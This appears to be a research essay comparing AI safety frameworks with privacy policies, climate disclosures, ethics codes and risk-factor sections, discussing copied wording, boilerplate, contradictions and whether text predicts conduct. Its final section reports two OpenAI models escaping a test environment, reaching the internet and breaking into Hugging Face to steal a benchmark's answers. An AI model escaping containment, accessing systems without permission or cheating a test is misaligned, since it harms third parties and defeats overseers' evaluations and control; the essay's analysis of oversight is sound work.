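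The thousands of close matches among the 10 million random pairs could come from a single widely used template, even though nearly every pair looks unrelated. If one website in 45 used the same template, or about 22,000 of a million websites, the chance that two randomly chosen sites both used it would be 1 in 45 × 45, or about 1 in 2,000. That would produce roughly 5,000 matches among 10 million pairs.

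*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) quotes a rule of thumb from a 2023 analysis by Brashear that policies with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 are probably the same policy with the organisation's name changed, with generators or templates the likely source. The 2026 paper adds that unrelated companies often organise their policies the same way, but accepts that this evidence is circumstantial. A direct test would compare companies known to use a template with companies known to have drafted their own policies.

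### Generators and app stores

Copying is easier to see in app stores, because small developers need a privacy policy and often have no lawyer. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2023) analysed the policies of about 475,000 iPhone apps and found that 65% may have used templates. *Is It a Trap?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 46,472 policies from Google's app store and found that about 20% could have come from ten online generators. The two figures are compatible, because a developer can use a template without using any of those ten generators.

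One tool, App Privacy Policy Generator, accounted for 72.7% of the policies that Pan and colleagues linked to generators. If their matching is right, this free website produced about one in seven of all the policies they collected. It asks developers a few questions and requires no registration. It did not claim that its output complied with the GDPR or with California's or Brazil's privacy law, while six of the ten generators claimed to comply with the GDPR and California's law. When Pan and colleagues used all ten to write policies for three invented apps, none produced policies that fully complied with these laws, and some of the text contradicted itself.

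A generator can also commit a developer to things they never chose. *Quality Assessment of Online Automated Privacy Policy Generators* (Sun, 2020) found that some generated policies left out essential items, while others included commitments that didn't match the questionnaire answers. The developer is still responsible for those commitments. The strongest reason to think copied wording can be a sign of a weak commitment is probably that sometimes nobody at the company decided to make it.

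Much of the reuse in app stores happens within one company. *VPVet* (2024) found that 54.5% of 3,521 virtual-reality apps with policies had a policy identical to another app's, even though the apps collected different data. Oculus used one document for 19 of its own apps. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Policies for Voice Assistant Applications* (2020) found that, among developers with more than one app for Amazon's Alexa, 77% of the apps had a duplicate policy link. One of these duplicated links was broken, leaving 217 apps without a readable policy.

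A company can reasonably have one privacy policy for all its products, and large companies with good lawyers often do. But a policy that covers nineteen apps has to describe everything any of them might do, so a user of one app learns very little from it. *PrivPRISM* (2026), a study of Android apps, finds that boilerplate policies may be compliant but "rarely align" with what the particular app does with data. AI companies face the same choice when they write one framework for several models, although a system card can supply the missing detail.

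### Policies that contradict themselves

Checking a policy for contradictions requires only its text. PolicyLint, a program that Andow and colleagues published in 2019, reduces each statement to who acts, what they do, which data is involved and who receives it. It also accounts for terms that include others, so a claim not to collect personal information conflicts with a statement that the app collects email addresses. Brackin (2026) reports in *Privacy Washing* that PolicyLint found contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 Android app policies.

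Brackin looked for a looser kind of contradiction, in which a reassuring promise conflicts with a practice described elsewhere in the same policy. Brackin compared 115 website policies from 2015 with 123 from 2026. Three language models split each policy into short statements and labelled them as commitments or practices. Filters then picked out pairs that might conflict, and a panel of three language models voted on each pair.

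All three judges called one pair of statements from the software company Notion a contradiction. Notion promised not to disclose user information to advertise other companies' products, but elsewhere it described disclosing online identifiers through advertising services in a way that might count as a "sale" under California law. The two statements arguably concern different things, since California law defines "sale" very broadly, but Brackin argues that an ordinary reader of the promise wouldn't expect the practice.

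The panel found at least one contradiction in 36.5% of the 2015 policies and 12.2% of the 2026 policies. These figures are not directly comparable, because Brackin had applied stricter filters to the newer set. In a second run, with different models and the same filters for both sets, the figures were about 25% and 13%. The figures rose to 41% and 20% when the judges considered every pair that the screening software had flagged, instead of only the pairs with similar wording.

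The same types of contradiction recurred eleven years apart. Most involved a company's promises about its own use of data or about sharing it with others. In the main runs, more than half the contradictions in each set involved sharing, but this fell to 43% with the second panel. The recurrence is also less surprising because the study compared statements in only six subject categories, and data use and sharing supplied many of the pairs that reached the judges.

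Brackin suggests that policies accumulate contradictions as different people add to them. A company might insert "we do not sell your personal information" to comply with California law without changing an older section on advertising partners. This is plausible, but Brackin didn't trace the history of each contradiction, and some have a simpler explanation. Kaleida Health, a hospital group in the 2015 set, had nine contradictions, mostly because health privacy law requires providers to state both a general rule about written permission and the exceptions to it.

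No independent expert has checked the judges' decisions, and the judges could have accepted false contradictions or rejected real ones. Brackin reviewed all 111 contradictions from the main runs and found none clearly mistaken. But in an earlier pilot, a human reviewer considered 45 of 71 flagged pairs genuine, and the panel rejected 57 of the 71. Brackin also has a commercial interest in privacy-policy software. The 2026 set includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's privacy policies. Neither company was among the 15 with contradictions in the main run, but the panel included models from both.

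A company can also avoid contradicting itself by promising very little. The models extracted only three commitments from Airbnb's policy, with about ten descriptions of practices for each, and the judges found no contradictions. Uber's policy had about 18 descriptions per commitment, but the judges found three contradictions. Across the 123 companies, Brackin found no significant link between this ratio and contradictions, though only 15 companies had contradictions, so the study could have detected only a strong link. Even so, a report that finds no contradictions in a safety framework should state how many commitments the framework makes.

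This kind of test would suit safety frameworks. Someone could pair the commitments in Anthropic's or OpenAI's voluntary framework with the practices in the same company's compliance framework. There would be few enough pairs for people to judge every one.

### Policies and what apps do

Researchers have also compared policies with what software does. PoliCheck, by some of the PolicyLint researchers, records the data that leaves an app, identifies who receives it, and checks whether the policy discloses that flow. Brackin reports that up to 42.4% of the apps PoliCheck examined behaved inconsistently with their policies. This is about three times the rate of internal contradictions in the PolicyLint study, though the two studies used different samples and definitions. A policy can be internally consistent and still misdescribe what the app does.

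Websites show a similar gap. Amos and colleagues compared privacy policies with earlier measurements of tracking. Policies mentioned cookies about as often as sites used them. But only 25.8% of policies in 2019 mentioned web beacons, tiny hidden images that report a visit, while 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites had them. The policies came from a wider range of sites, and some companies may have left the explanation to the advertising firm's own policy. About a fifth of websites linked to at least one other policy, which a visitor would also have had to read to get the full account.

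Apple's privacy labels give researchers a second statement to compare with each app's privacy policy. Since December 2020, developers have had to fill in a short standard form for each app, and Apple doesn't verify their answers. Ali and colleagues found that 97% of apps labelled as collecting no data had a privacy policy indicating that they did collect some.

Templates could account for part of this. A general policy may mention data that the app never handles, which would make the policy wrong and not the label. But other evidence suggests that many of the labels are wrong. Ali and colleagues cite a study of 1,759 iPhone apps in which 80% of those labelled as collecting no data contained at least one tracking library. Ali and colleagues also recorded the network traffic of 30 apps and found that the apps' behaviour differed from both the labels and the policies.

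Regulators can act when a company's practices don't match its privacy wording. In September 2025, the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million after California's privacy agency found that clicking the standard "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on its website didn't stop trackers from passing on data.

### Where the comparison fails

Twelve companies' safety frameworks are too few for most of these methods. Pan and colleagues could estimate one generator's share of the market because they had tens of thousands of policies. With twelve frameworks, a single company that adopted METR's example would change the figure by about eight percentage points. A hobbyist with a flashlight app may also paste in a privacy policy without reading it, whereas OpenAI and Google have lawyers who go through every line, so a large AI company that uses borrowed wording has probably at least considered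 it.

AI companies have few enough of these documents that people can read them, which removes one source of error. The privacy researchers needed software to label privacy policies, and much of the uncertainty in their results comes from that software.

It is harder to check whether an AI company follows its safety framework than whether an app follows its privacy policy. Anyone can install an app and record the data it sends, without the developer's permission. Outsiders can check that a system card came out with a model, and they can test how the released model responds to dangerous requests. But most of what a framework promises happens inside the company before release. Outsiders can't watch the company protect its model weights or decide that a model has stayed below a threshold.

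Many of the most important promises in safety frameworks are also harder to check than privacy policies because they are conditional. An app that shares its users' location does so every day, so if its privacy policy says otherwise, there is soon evidence that the policy is false. An AI company might promise to halt development if a model becomes too dangerous for it to secure. Until a model reaches that point, even an inspector with full access to the company couldn't tell whether the company would keep its promise.

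## Sustainability reports, ethics codes and risk disclosures

Companies' climate statements resemble safety frameworks more closely than privacy policies do, because they contain many promises about the future. Climate researchers can also compare those promises with each large company's yearly greenhouse-gas emissions figures, but AI safety has no equivalent measure. Researchers have tested annual reports against share prices, while studies of ethics codes have mostly compared the codes with one another.

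### Cheap talk about the climate

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that the speaker loses nothing by making. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much of it companies' annual reports contain. They collected 14,584 reports for the years 2010 to 2020 from about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index.

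They sorted the text with ClimateBERT, a small language model that they had trained further on about two million paragraphs from news articles, research abstracts and company reports. They chose a language model over a keyword search partly because other researchers had found that companies adjust their wording when they expect software to read it. The model picks out commitments and actions on climate change, then labels each one as specific or unspecific. The index is a simple fraction:

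cheap talk index = unspecific climate commitments / all climate commitments

For example, "We will cut our factories' emissions by 40% by 2030" would be specific, while "We are committed to a greener future" would not. If 13 of a report's 20 commitments are nonspecific, its index is 0.65.

A precise target lowers the index even if the company copied it from a competitor, because the calculation doesn't compare companies with one another. The index also doesn't measure how much a company promises. A company could bring it to zero either by making every vague commitment precise or by deleting them all, as long as at least one specific commitment remained.

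Altiorem, an online library of sustainable finance research, reports in a summary under the same title that the index rose by nearly 80% between 2010 and 2020. The increase was largest in finance and utilities. Energy companies made fewer climate commitments over the period, but a larger share of those commitments were vague.

Bingler and colleagues expected three climate initiatives to reduce cheap talk. In slides presenting the work, Bingler and colleagues give these differences in the index, in percentage points, after allowing for companies' finances, country, sector and year:

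| Initiative | What it involves | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD | The company publicly supports a set of recommendations on what to disclose | +3.9 | +2.5 (weak evidence) |
| Science Based Targets | The company announces a target that a third party will verify | +0.1 (no clear difference) | +0.1 (no clear difference) |
| Climate Action 100+ | A group of investors picks the company and presses it to act | −3.6 | −4.1 |

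Companies that supported the TCFD, a task force on climate-related financial disclosures, were therefore somewhat vaguer than similar companies that didn't. Only pressure from investors was associated with more specific commitments. In Bingler and colleagues' data, announcing a science-based target made no clear difference to how specific the rest of a company's promises were. This is the most surprising result because, as *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) explains, some companies are usually expected to adopt verifiable commitments like these to distinguish themselves from competitors.

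These comparisons are between companies, so they don't show that an initiative changed how any company writes. Companies choose whether to support the TCFD, and one that wants to improve its image may support it and still write vague promises. Investors choose which companies Climate Action 100+ targets, and those companies may already have had more detailed plans. Even so, the pattern gives little support to the idea that signing up to a voluntary standard makes promises more precise. The Seoul commitments, which sixteen AI organisations signed up to, are also voluntary.

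### Vague promises and emissions

Companies with a higher cheap talk index increased their emissions faster only in 2017–2020, not across the full period, so the link is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The coefficient for total emissions in those years was 0.32. If the researchers measured emissions growth as a proportion, a company whose index was 10 points higher would have increased its emissions about 3 percentage points faster.

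Total emissions include those of suppliers and customers, which are hard to measure and only partly under a company's control. The link with emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys was significant in only one of the two versions of the 2017–2020 analysis. The whole model, including country, sector and year, explained about 7% of the variation in total emissions growth, so knowing how vaguely a company writes would do little to help predict its emissions.

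Bingler and colleagues also compared the index with a score for negative news coverage of environmental incidents. Companies with more cheap talk had more negative coverage in the same year and slightly more a year later. This could mean that companies make vague promises to repair their reputations, or that vague promises are a sign of poor management.

These tests needed thousands of observations to find fairly small effects. The emissions analysis used 11,237 observations for the full period and 4,690 for the later years. Twelve safety frameworks would be far too few for such a test.

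### Reports from the same region or industry

*Glitter or Gold* (Bronzini, Lepri and colleagues, 2023) found that companies from the same region or sector tended to disclose similar things in their sustainability reports. The study gathered 6,456 reports and selected 124 companies from 15 countries and 11 sectors. It used a language model to extract the actions that each company described and link them to subjects such as biodiversity or employee safety.

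The method measures similarity of content. It discards the original sentences, so it can't show whether one company copied from another. Two drinks manufacturers will both report on water because they use a lot of it, and two AI companies will both write about biological weapons, even if neither copied the other.

Bronzini and colleagues also found that disclosure affected companies' environmental, social and governance ratings more than financial or other company data did. Companies that covered more subjects tended to score better. This matters for anyone who wants to test documents against an outside score.

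This is partly because Refinitiv, which supplied the ratings, gives low scores for a lack of transparency as well as for poor performance. Comparing the detail in companies' reports with their ratings therefore partly compares the reports with themselves. The same problem would arise in comparing the wording of safety frameworks with SaferAI's grades, which are based on those frameworks.

The kind of document a company chooses can also matter. The TCFD asked for climate information in annual reports, sustainability reports or separate documents. *Paradigm Shift in Sustainability Disclosure Analysis* (Ni, Bingler and colleagues, 2023) says most companies chose sustainability reports because they worried about legal liability in their annual reports and because sustainability reports needed little or no outside checking. Anthropic and OpenAI also divide their commitments between a voluntary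 framework and a compliance framework, and the climate experience is a reason to check which of the two contains the more precise promises.

Ni and colleagues built ChatReport, a tool that scores sustainability reports from 0 to 100 on how closely they follow the TCFD's guidelines. They caution that the scores may contain errors and that the tool evaluates a company's disclosures without directly measuring what the company has done.

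### Copied codes of ethics

The closest precedent for comparing safety frameworks is a study of codes of ethics. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to disclose whether they had a code of ethics for senior managers. The main stock exchanges required every listed company to have one. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, wrote that "ethics codes do, and should, vary from company to company".

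In *Commonality in Codes of Ethics* (2009), Margaret Forster, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald measured how much companies' codes of ethics varied. They collected the codes of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and of a separate sample of small firms. The University of Notre Dame's *Code of Ethics Data* page lists the collection. They used a program to split each code into sentences and search the other codes for exact matches. The codes of the S&P 500 companies had an average of 36.8 exact sentence matches, and a few companies' codes were essentially identical.

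The average of 37 matching sentences is hard to interpret without knowing how many sentences a code had. The typical code at the time had about 6,000 words, or 300 sentences if each had 20 words, so 37 sentences would be about 12% of it. The 2.5 billion comparisons suggest shorter codes. Comparing every pair of sentences once would take that many comparisons if there were about 70,000 sentences, or roughly 140 per company, and 37 sentences would then be 26% of a code. Both estimates assume that each match is a different sentence. If a sentence that appeared in ten other codes counted as ten matches, the shared portion would be smaller.

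Exact matching also misses much copied text, because changing one word or inserting the company's name prevents a match. Most sentences in the governance passage that xAI's framework shares with OpenAI's differ by a name or a phrase, so few would match exactly. An exact match between sentences of ordinary length, however, is strong evidence of a common source.

### Should statements of values be original?

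Forster, Loughran and McDonald argued that legal writing often requires duplication, but that companies should hold statements of values to a higher standard of originality. They also saw signs of isomorphism, with smaller firms under pressure to conform.

There is a good case for this distinction. Lawyers reuse insider-trading clauses because the law is the same for every company and people already know what the clauses mean. Rewriting them would add risk without adding information. But a statement of values is supposed to tell employees what their company cares about, and managers who copied one may never have discussed that.

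Originality is poor evidence of sincerity. In 1913, the founder of the retailer J. C. Penney based one of the first corporate codes on the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you. The rule was already very familiar, but that is no reason to think he didn't mean it. A communications department can also write an original statement of values that has no effect on anyone's work.

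The distinction is still useful for safety frameworks, which contain both legal text and descriptions of a company's own judgement. There is little reason to object when a company copies its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law. It would be more worrying to find a competitor's sentences where a company explains why it is willing to build a technology it considers dangerous, or how much risk it will accept.

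When ethics codes became mandatory, the chief executive of one American company told an employee to find out what other companies were doing and put together something similar. The employee described this anonymously to researchers who had examined the 2004 codes of 75 companies in five industries. The content and language of those codes had converged in ways regulators hadn't wanted, and much of the text was too vague to restrict anyone's behaviour.

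The sections on financial reporting were an exception. They also contained standard legal wording, but they gave employees concrete guidance and required honest accounts. Enron had failed in financial reporting, and companies apparently took that part of the law more seriously. Because these sections combined copied text with useful instructions, a high matching score would not have identified the empty parts of the codes.

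### Codes ten years later

Loughran and McDonald returned to the subject with James Otteson, comparing the 2008 and 2019 ethics codes of 347 companies that were still operating. Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes the project as a study of how companies' public ethics documents responded to greater scrutiny. The average length of the codes grew by 29%, from 6,054 words to 7,821. Uses of the phrase "speak up" rose from 48 to 766, and terms such as "trafficking" and "sustainability" became much more common.

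The manufacturer 3M cut more than 97% of its ethics code and replaced a long list of rules with three questions for employees to ask themselves. AT&T changed about ten words of its code in eleven years.

A change in the length of a public ethics code is easy to misread. AT&T had a separate code of business conduct that seems to have been written mainly for employees, and the drug company Eli Lilly had shortened its public code to a statement of values that referred readers to a longer rulebook. A researcher who read only the public codes would conclude that AT&T had ignored a decade of change and that Eli Lilly had abandoned most of its rules. AI companies also keep internal procedures that outsiders can't read, so a short or unchanged framework may understate what a company requires of its staff.

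Counting the subjects in the 2019 codes also has limits. A travel company that adds the word "trafficking" may have trained its staff to recognise victims, or it may have noticed that investors were asking about the issue. Loughran, McDonald and Otteson considered window dressing a possible motive, but some groups of words were linked to outside measures of ethical behaviour, which suggested to them that it was not the whole explanation. One of those measures was MSCI's environmental, social and governance ratings. If these ratings reward disclosure, as Refinitiv's do, they are a weak check on whether the words reflect behaviour.

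### When accounting rules reduced boilerplate

Annual reports provide better evidence on whether regulation can make boilerplate less common. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (*Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, 2014) studied 87,608 English-language annual reports from 1998 to 2011, published by more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States. They counted a whole sentence as boilerplate if it contained a phrase common in reports from the company's home country, excluding phrases that probably came from mandatory disclosures.

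Many of these countries required companies to adopt International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a shared set of accounting rules, during the period. This let Lang and Stice-Lawrence compare changes in the reports of companies that had to adopt the rules with changes in reports elsewhere. Reports under the new rules became longer, contained a smaller proportion of boilerplate, and became more similar to those of other companies in the same industry.

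Boilerplate could fall while similarity rose because the two measures capture different things. The similarity score compares the vocabulary of a company's report with that of 30 companies of similar size in its industry. IFRS requires companies to discuss the same subjects, such as pensions, leases and financial instruments, so their vocabularies converge. But each company has to describe its own pensions and leases, so less of the report consists of phrases that any company could use.

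The same thing could happen with safety frameworks written for the EU Code. If the frameworks of 2026 are more alike than those of 2025, that could be because more companies are discussing the same risks in detail. A researcher would need to measure boilerplate separately to find out.

Safety frameworks may not develop in the same way, however. Companies reporting under IFRS must meet detailed requirements, and auditors check their accounts. Reports checked by the largest audit firms contained less boilerplate, although this result was weaker when Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared each company only with itself over time. Companies writing safety frameworks have newer and less detailed rules, and no comparable profession checks what they write.

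Lang and Stice-Lawrence also found that companies with less boilerplate tended to have more easily traded shares, more institutional investors and more analysts following them. When companies adopted IFRS, those whose reports improved most gained most on these measures, while those whose boilerplate increased gained little or nothing.

The direction of causation is hard to establish. Companies with many analysts may write better reports because the analysts ask difficult questions. Lang and Stice-Lawrence tried to address this by comparing each year's text with later outcomes and using each company's own earlier reports as a baseline. *Discussion of "Textual analysis and international financial reporting"* (Chen and Li, 2015) examines alternative explanations for both the improvement in the text and its link to investors. One possibility is that some countries enforced their accounting rules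 more strictly at about the time they adopted IFRS, which could have improved the reports even without the new standards.

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that American companies' annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate and more text carried over from the previous year. The United States had detailed accounting rules and an active regulator throughout this period, so regulation doesn't reliably reduce boilerplate. Its effect probably depends on whether a rule requires facts about the company or only a discussion of a subject.

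### Specific warnings about risk

Since December 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to discuss their most significant risks in a "risk factors" section of their annual reports, but it doesn't require any figures. Critics soon complained that the sections were generic. When the building-materials company Eagle Materials warned that economic conditions might affect its pension assets, an SEC official replied that it was "not readily apparent why such risk would be unique to you".

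In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) examined whether investors learn more from specific warnings. They used software that recognises seven kinds of detail: names of people, places and organisations, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times.

specificity = number of these details / number of words

One of their examples, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", scores 0.22 because two of its nine words are names. The same warning without the names, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", would score 0. Accounting students scored a sample of risk sections by hand, and their scores correlated closely with the software's.

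The study covered 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. On average, the risk sections contained about five details per hundred words, fewer than the rest of the report. Over time, companies wrote longer risk sections with more details, but the length grew faster than the number of details. Website privacy policies changed in much the same way after the GDPR.

Hope and colleagues then measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, relative to its expected movement in the three days around publication. Prices moved more when risk sections were more specific, which suggests that investors learned something from them. The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to an average movement of about 4%.

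Hope and colleagues tested whether companies with specific risk sections simply have more volatile shares. They compared each company's 2006 risk section with its share-price movements in 2001–2004, before the section existed, and found no link. This makes it less likely that a lasting feature of the companies explains the result, though a company's circumstances could have changed between the two periods.

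When tested separately, money, percentages, dates and times were clearly linked to share-price movements, but people, places and organisations were not. This suggests giving numerical thresholds and deadlines in a safety framework more weight than references to well-known institutions. A framework that mentions METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and several technical standards could score well on specificity without committing the company to anything.

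The formula can also miss firm commitments. "We will not release the model until outside experts have tested it" scores 0 because it contains no name, number or date, while "We may consult outside experts in London in March" scores 0.22. Adapting the measure for safety frameworks would require counting named tests, assigned roles and stated consequences, and separately recording how firmly the company commits itself.

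### Reasons for staying vague

Companies sometimes have good reasons to leave out details. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research and development, and so had more secrets to protect, wrote less specific risk sections. They found the link between specificity and share prices only among companies with fewer secrets.

Some details in AI companies' frameworks could help attackers as well as competitors. A precise description of how a company protects its model weights, for example, might help someone steal them. Generic wording in a security section is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than generic wording about, for instance, who has the authority to delay a release.

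Specific text can also help expert readers. From 2007, the investment bank Morgan Stanley required its analysts to add to their main forecast an estimate of what a share would be worth in a good year and in a bad year. A wide gap between the two should mean the share is harder to predict. Hope and colleagues compared 627 such forecasts with what happened over the following year. The gap was a reliable guide for companies whose risk sections were in the most specific fifth, but not for those in the least specific fifth.

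Experiments show that details also affect how people feel about a company. In *Fruitless effort*, people who weren't professional investors judged a company more favourably when they read a specific account of how it managed risk than when they read none. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* found that specific details made people more willing to invest when a warning focused on the causes of a risk, because the risk then seemed more knowable. The result was different when the warning focused on the consequences.

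These reactions could be mistaken if the details are irrelevant or invented. A company that makes up figures in its annual report risks penalties and lawsuits, which gives readers some reason to trust the figures. Readers have less protection with a voluntary safety framework, so its specific details are useful evidence only if someone can check them.

### What share prices can't test

The findings on annual reports depend on investors, who have money at stake and react within days. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA are publicly traded, so someone could in principle repeat Hope and colleagues' test with their safety frameworks, but a new framework is a minor event for companies of that size. System cards also usually come out with a new model, so the share price will mostly reflect what investors think of the product.

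Share prices are also a poor measure of harm to the public because they reflect expected profits, and much of the damage from a biological weapon or a large cyberattack would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Investors might even welcome a weaker framework if it let the company release models sooner, so a price rise after such a revision would show that they had noticed the change without showing that the public was safer.

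Researchers also don't yet have a collection of court cases to compare with the wording of safety frameworks. Investors who lose money after a misleading annual report can sue, and the loss is fairly easy to calculate. But California's frontier AI law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, so someone who relied on a false statement in a safety framework can't sue the company under that law. Court records may eventually show which vague commitments judges consider misleading.

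## Whether similar wording goes with similar conduct

Without share prices or court rulings to go by, the only way to tell whether shared wording matters is to look at what AI companies have done. Researchers have scored some of that conduct, and in 2026 several companies ran into the kind of trouble they had written their frameworks for. The results are easier to interpret with some idea of why the documents are alike, because each explanation implies different conduct.

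### Five explanations for similar text

The companies may be learning from one another. They build similar models with similar dangers, so a test that works at one company will probably work at another, and rewriting it just to be original would waste time. This explanation fits two footnotes in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

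Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations can grow more alike without getting better at their work. They described three pressures that cause this: demands from governments and other powerful bodies, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and the shared training and contacts of professionals. AI companies face all three, since they answer to the same regulators, can't yet measure which safeguards work best, and hire from the same small group of specialists. They can therefore grow more alike even if everyone involved is sincere.

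John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them to. If a policy gets in the way of daily work, the organisation publicly keeps the policy, carries on with the work and avoids close inspection, which is known as decoupling. Zhu contrasts this with "structural secrecy", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation for the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which specialists each had some of the relevant information but nobody had all of it. Structural secrecy would leave gaps in a changelog more or less at random, whereas decoupling would leave more gaps where a commitment had become weaker, which is what Zhu found.

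Lawyers have a reason to reuse wording that a regulator has already accepted, because its meaning is less likely to be disputed. California's ban on false statements about compliance also gives companies a reason to promise little, so a cautious company may behave better than its framework suggests.

Finally, companies may want common terms so that outsiders can compare one company with another. OpenAI has promised to develop standards with other leading companies, "with or without government support".

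| Explanation | Where wording should match most | What to expect of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Shared learning | Tests and procedures that have worked | Practices converge too, and change after an accident |
| Isomorphism | Passages that regulators, respected companies or professionals favour | Visible practices converge, whether or not they work |
| Decoupling | Broad promises that reassure outsiders | Practices vary, most of all where nobody can check |
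| Legal caution | Definitions and conditions | Companies keep to the letter and sometimes do more |
| Coordination | Names of risks, tests and levels | Companies publish results that outsiders can compare |

Similar text can't settle which explanation is right, because all five predict it. Suppose shared learning and decoupling would each produce a given matching passage nine times in ten. Finding the match then doesn't change the odds between them. Different explanations can also be true of different passages in one document. A company might copy a definition from the law to be safe, a test from a competitor because it works, and a statement of values because everyone else has one.

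### Sixteen companies, one set of promises

The White House commitments come close to an experiment, because the companies all signed nearly the same text. Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The 2023 versions differed mainly in scope, with the July one covering models more powerful than any then available and the September one covering models more powerful than the company's own best.

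In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a verbatim excerpt. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

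Companies that had made nearly identical promises had very different records. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%. Companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models.

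The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the other results. There were three questions and none of the other five companies got full marks, so the average can't have been higher than 20.8%. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

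This is roughly what decoupling predicts, with good records on visible and profitable activities and poor ones on expensive activities that outsiders can't see. But there are innocent explanations. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points for security, so a company can disclose something about its security.

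The scores also depend on what companies wrote about themselves, so they measure documented conduct at best. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

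Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. They may have learned from one another or felt pressure to keep up, but they are also mostly very large companies with more people to write reports. The first seven signatories also did better than the next eight (69.0% against 44.6%), and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed, so the study can't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour.

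### What companies disclose

Disclosure is easier to measure than most conduct because it consists of publishing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14.

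These results don't correspond closely to the companies' published frameworks. IBM didn't have a full safety framework, yet it disclosed six things that no other company did. xAI had a framework with numerical limits but tied for last.

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. If so, the companies have grown alike in conduct as well as in text. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba also ranked in the middle and are not members, so membership can't be the whole explanation.

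Companies with similar documents can also differ consistently, with one disclosing more than the other. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except rewards for reporting AI flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data, and it disclosed other things that OpenAI did not.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues had changed the questions substantially and had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025.

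### OpenAI's promise to halt development

Events in 2026 tested one of the strictest promises in any framework, OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model at its Critical level until the company had specified good enough safeguards. A model reached that level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it could invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

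In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, used an unknown flaw to escape a test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several critics interviewed by Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, thought this met or appeared to meet the Critical definition. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought this could be disputed because it was unclear whether the flaws covered "all severity levels".

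But that phrase appears in only one of the two alternatives. The other has no severity requirement, though people could still argue about whether the attack was new or the target well protected. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had met the definition.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Some training of the Astra model continued where it met the new security rules.

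On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this and called Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI therefore hadn't classified the models that broke into Hugging Face as Critical.

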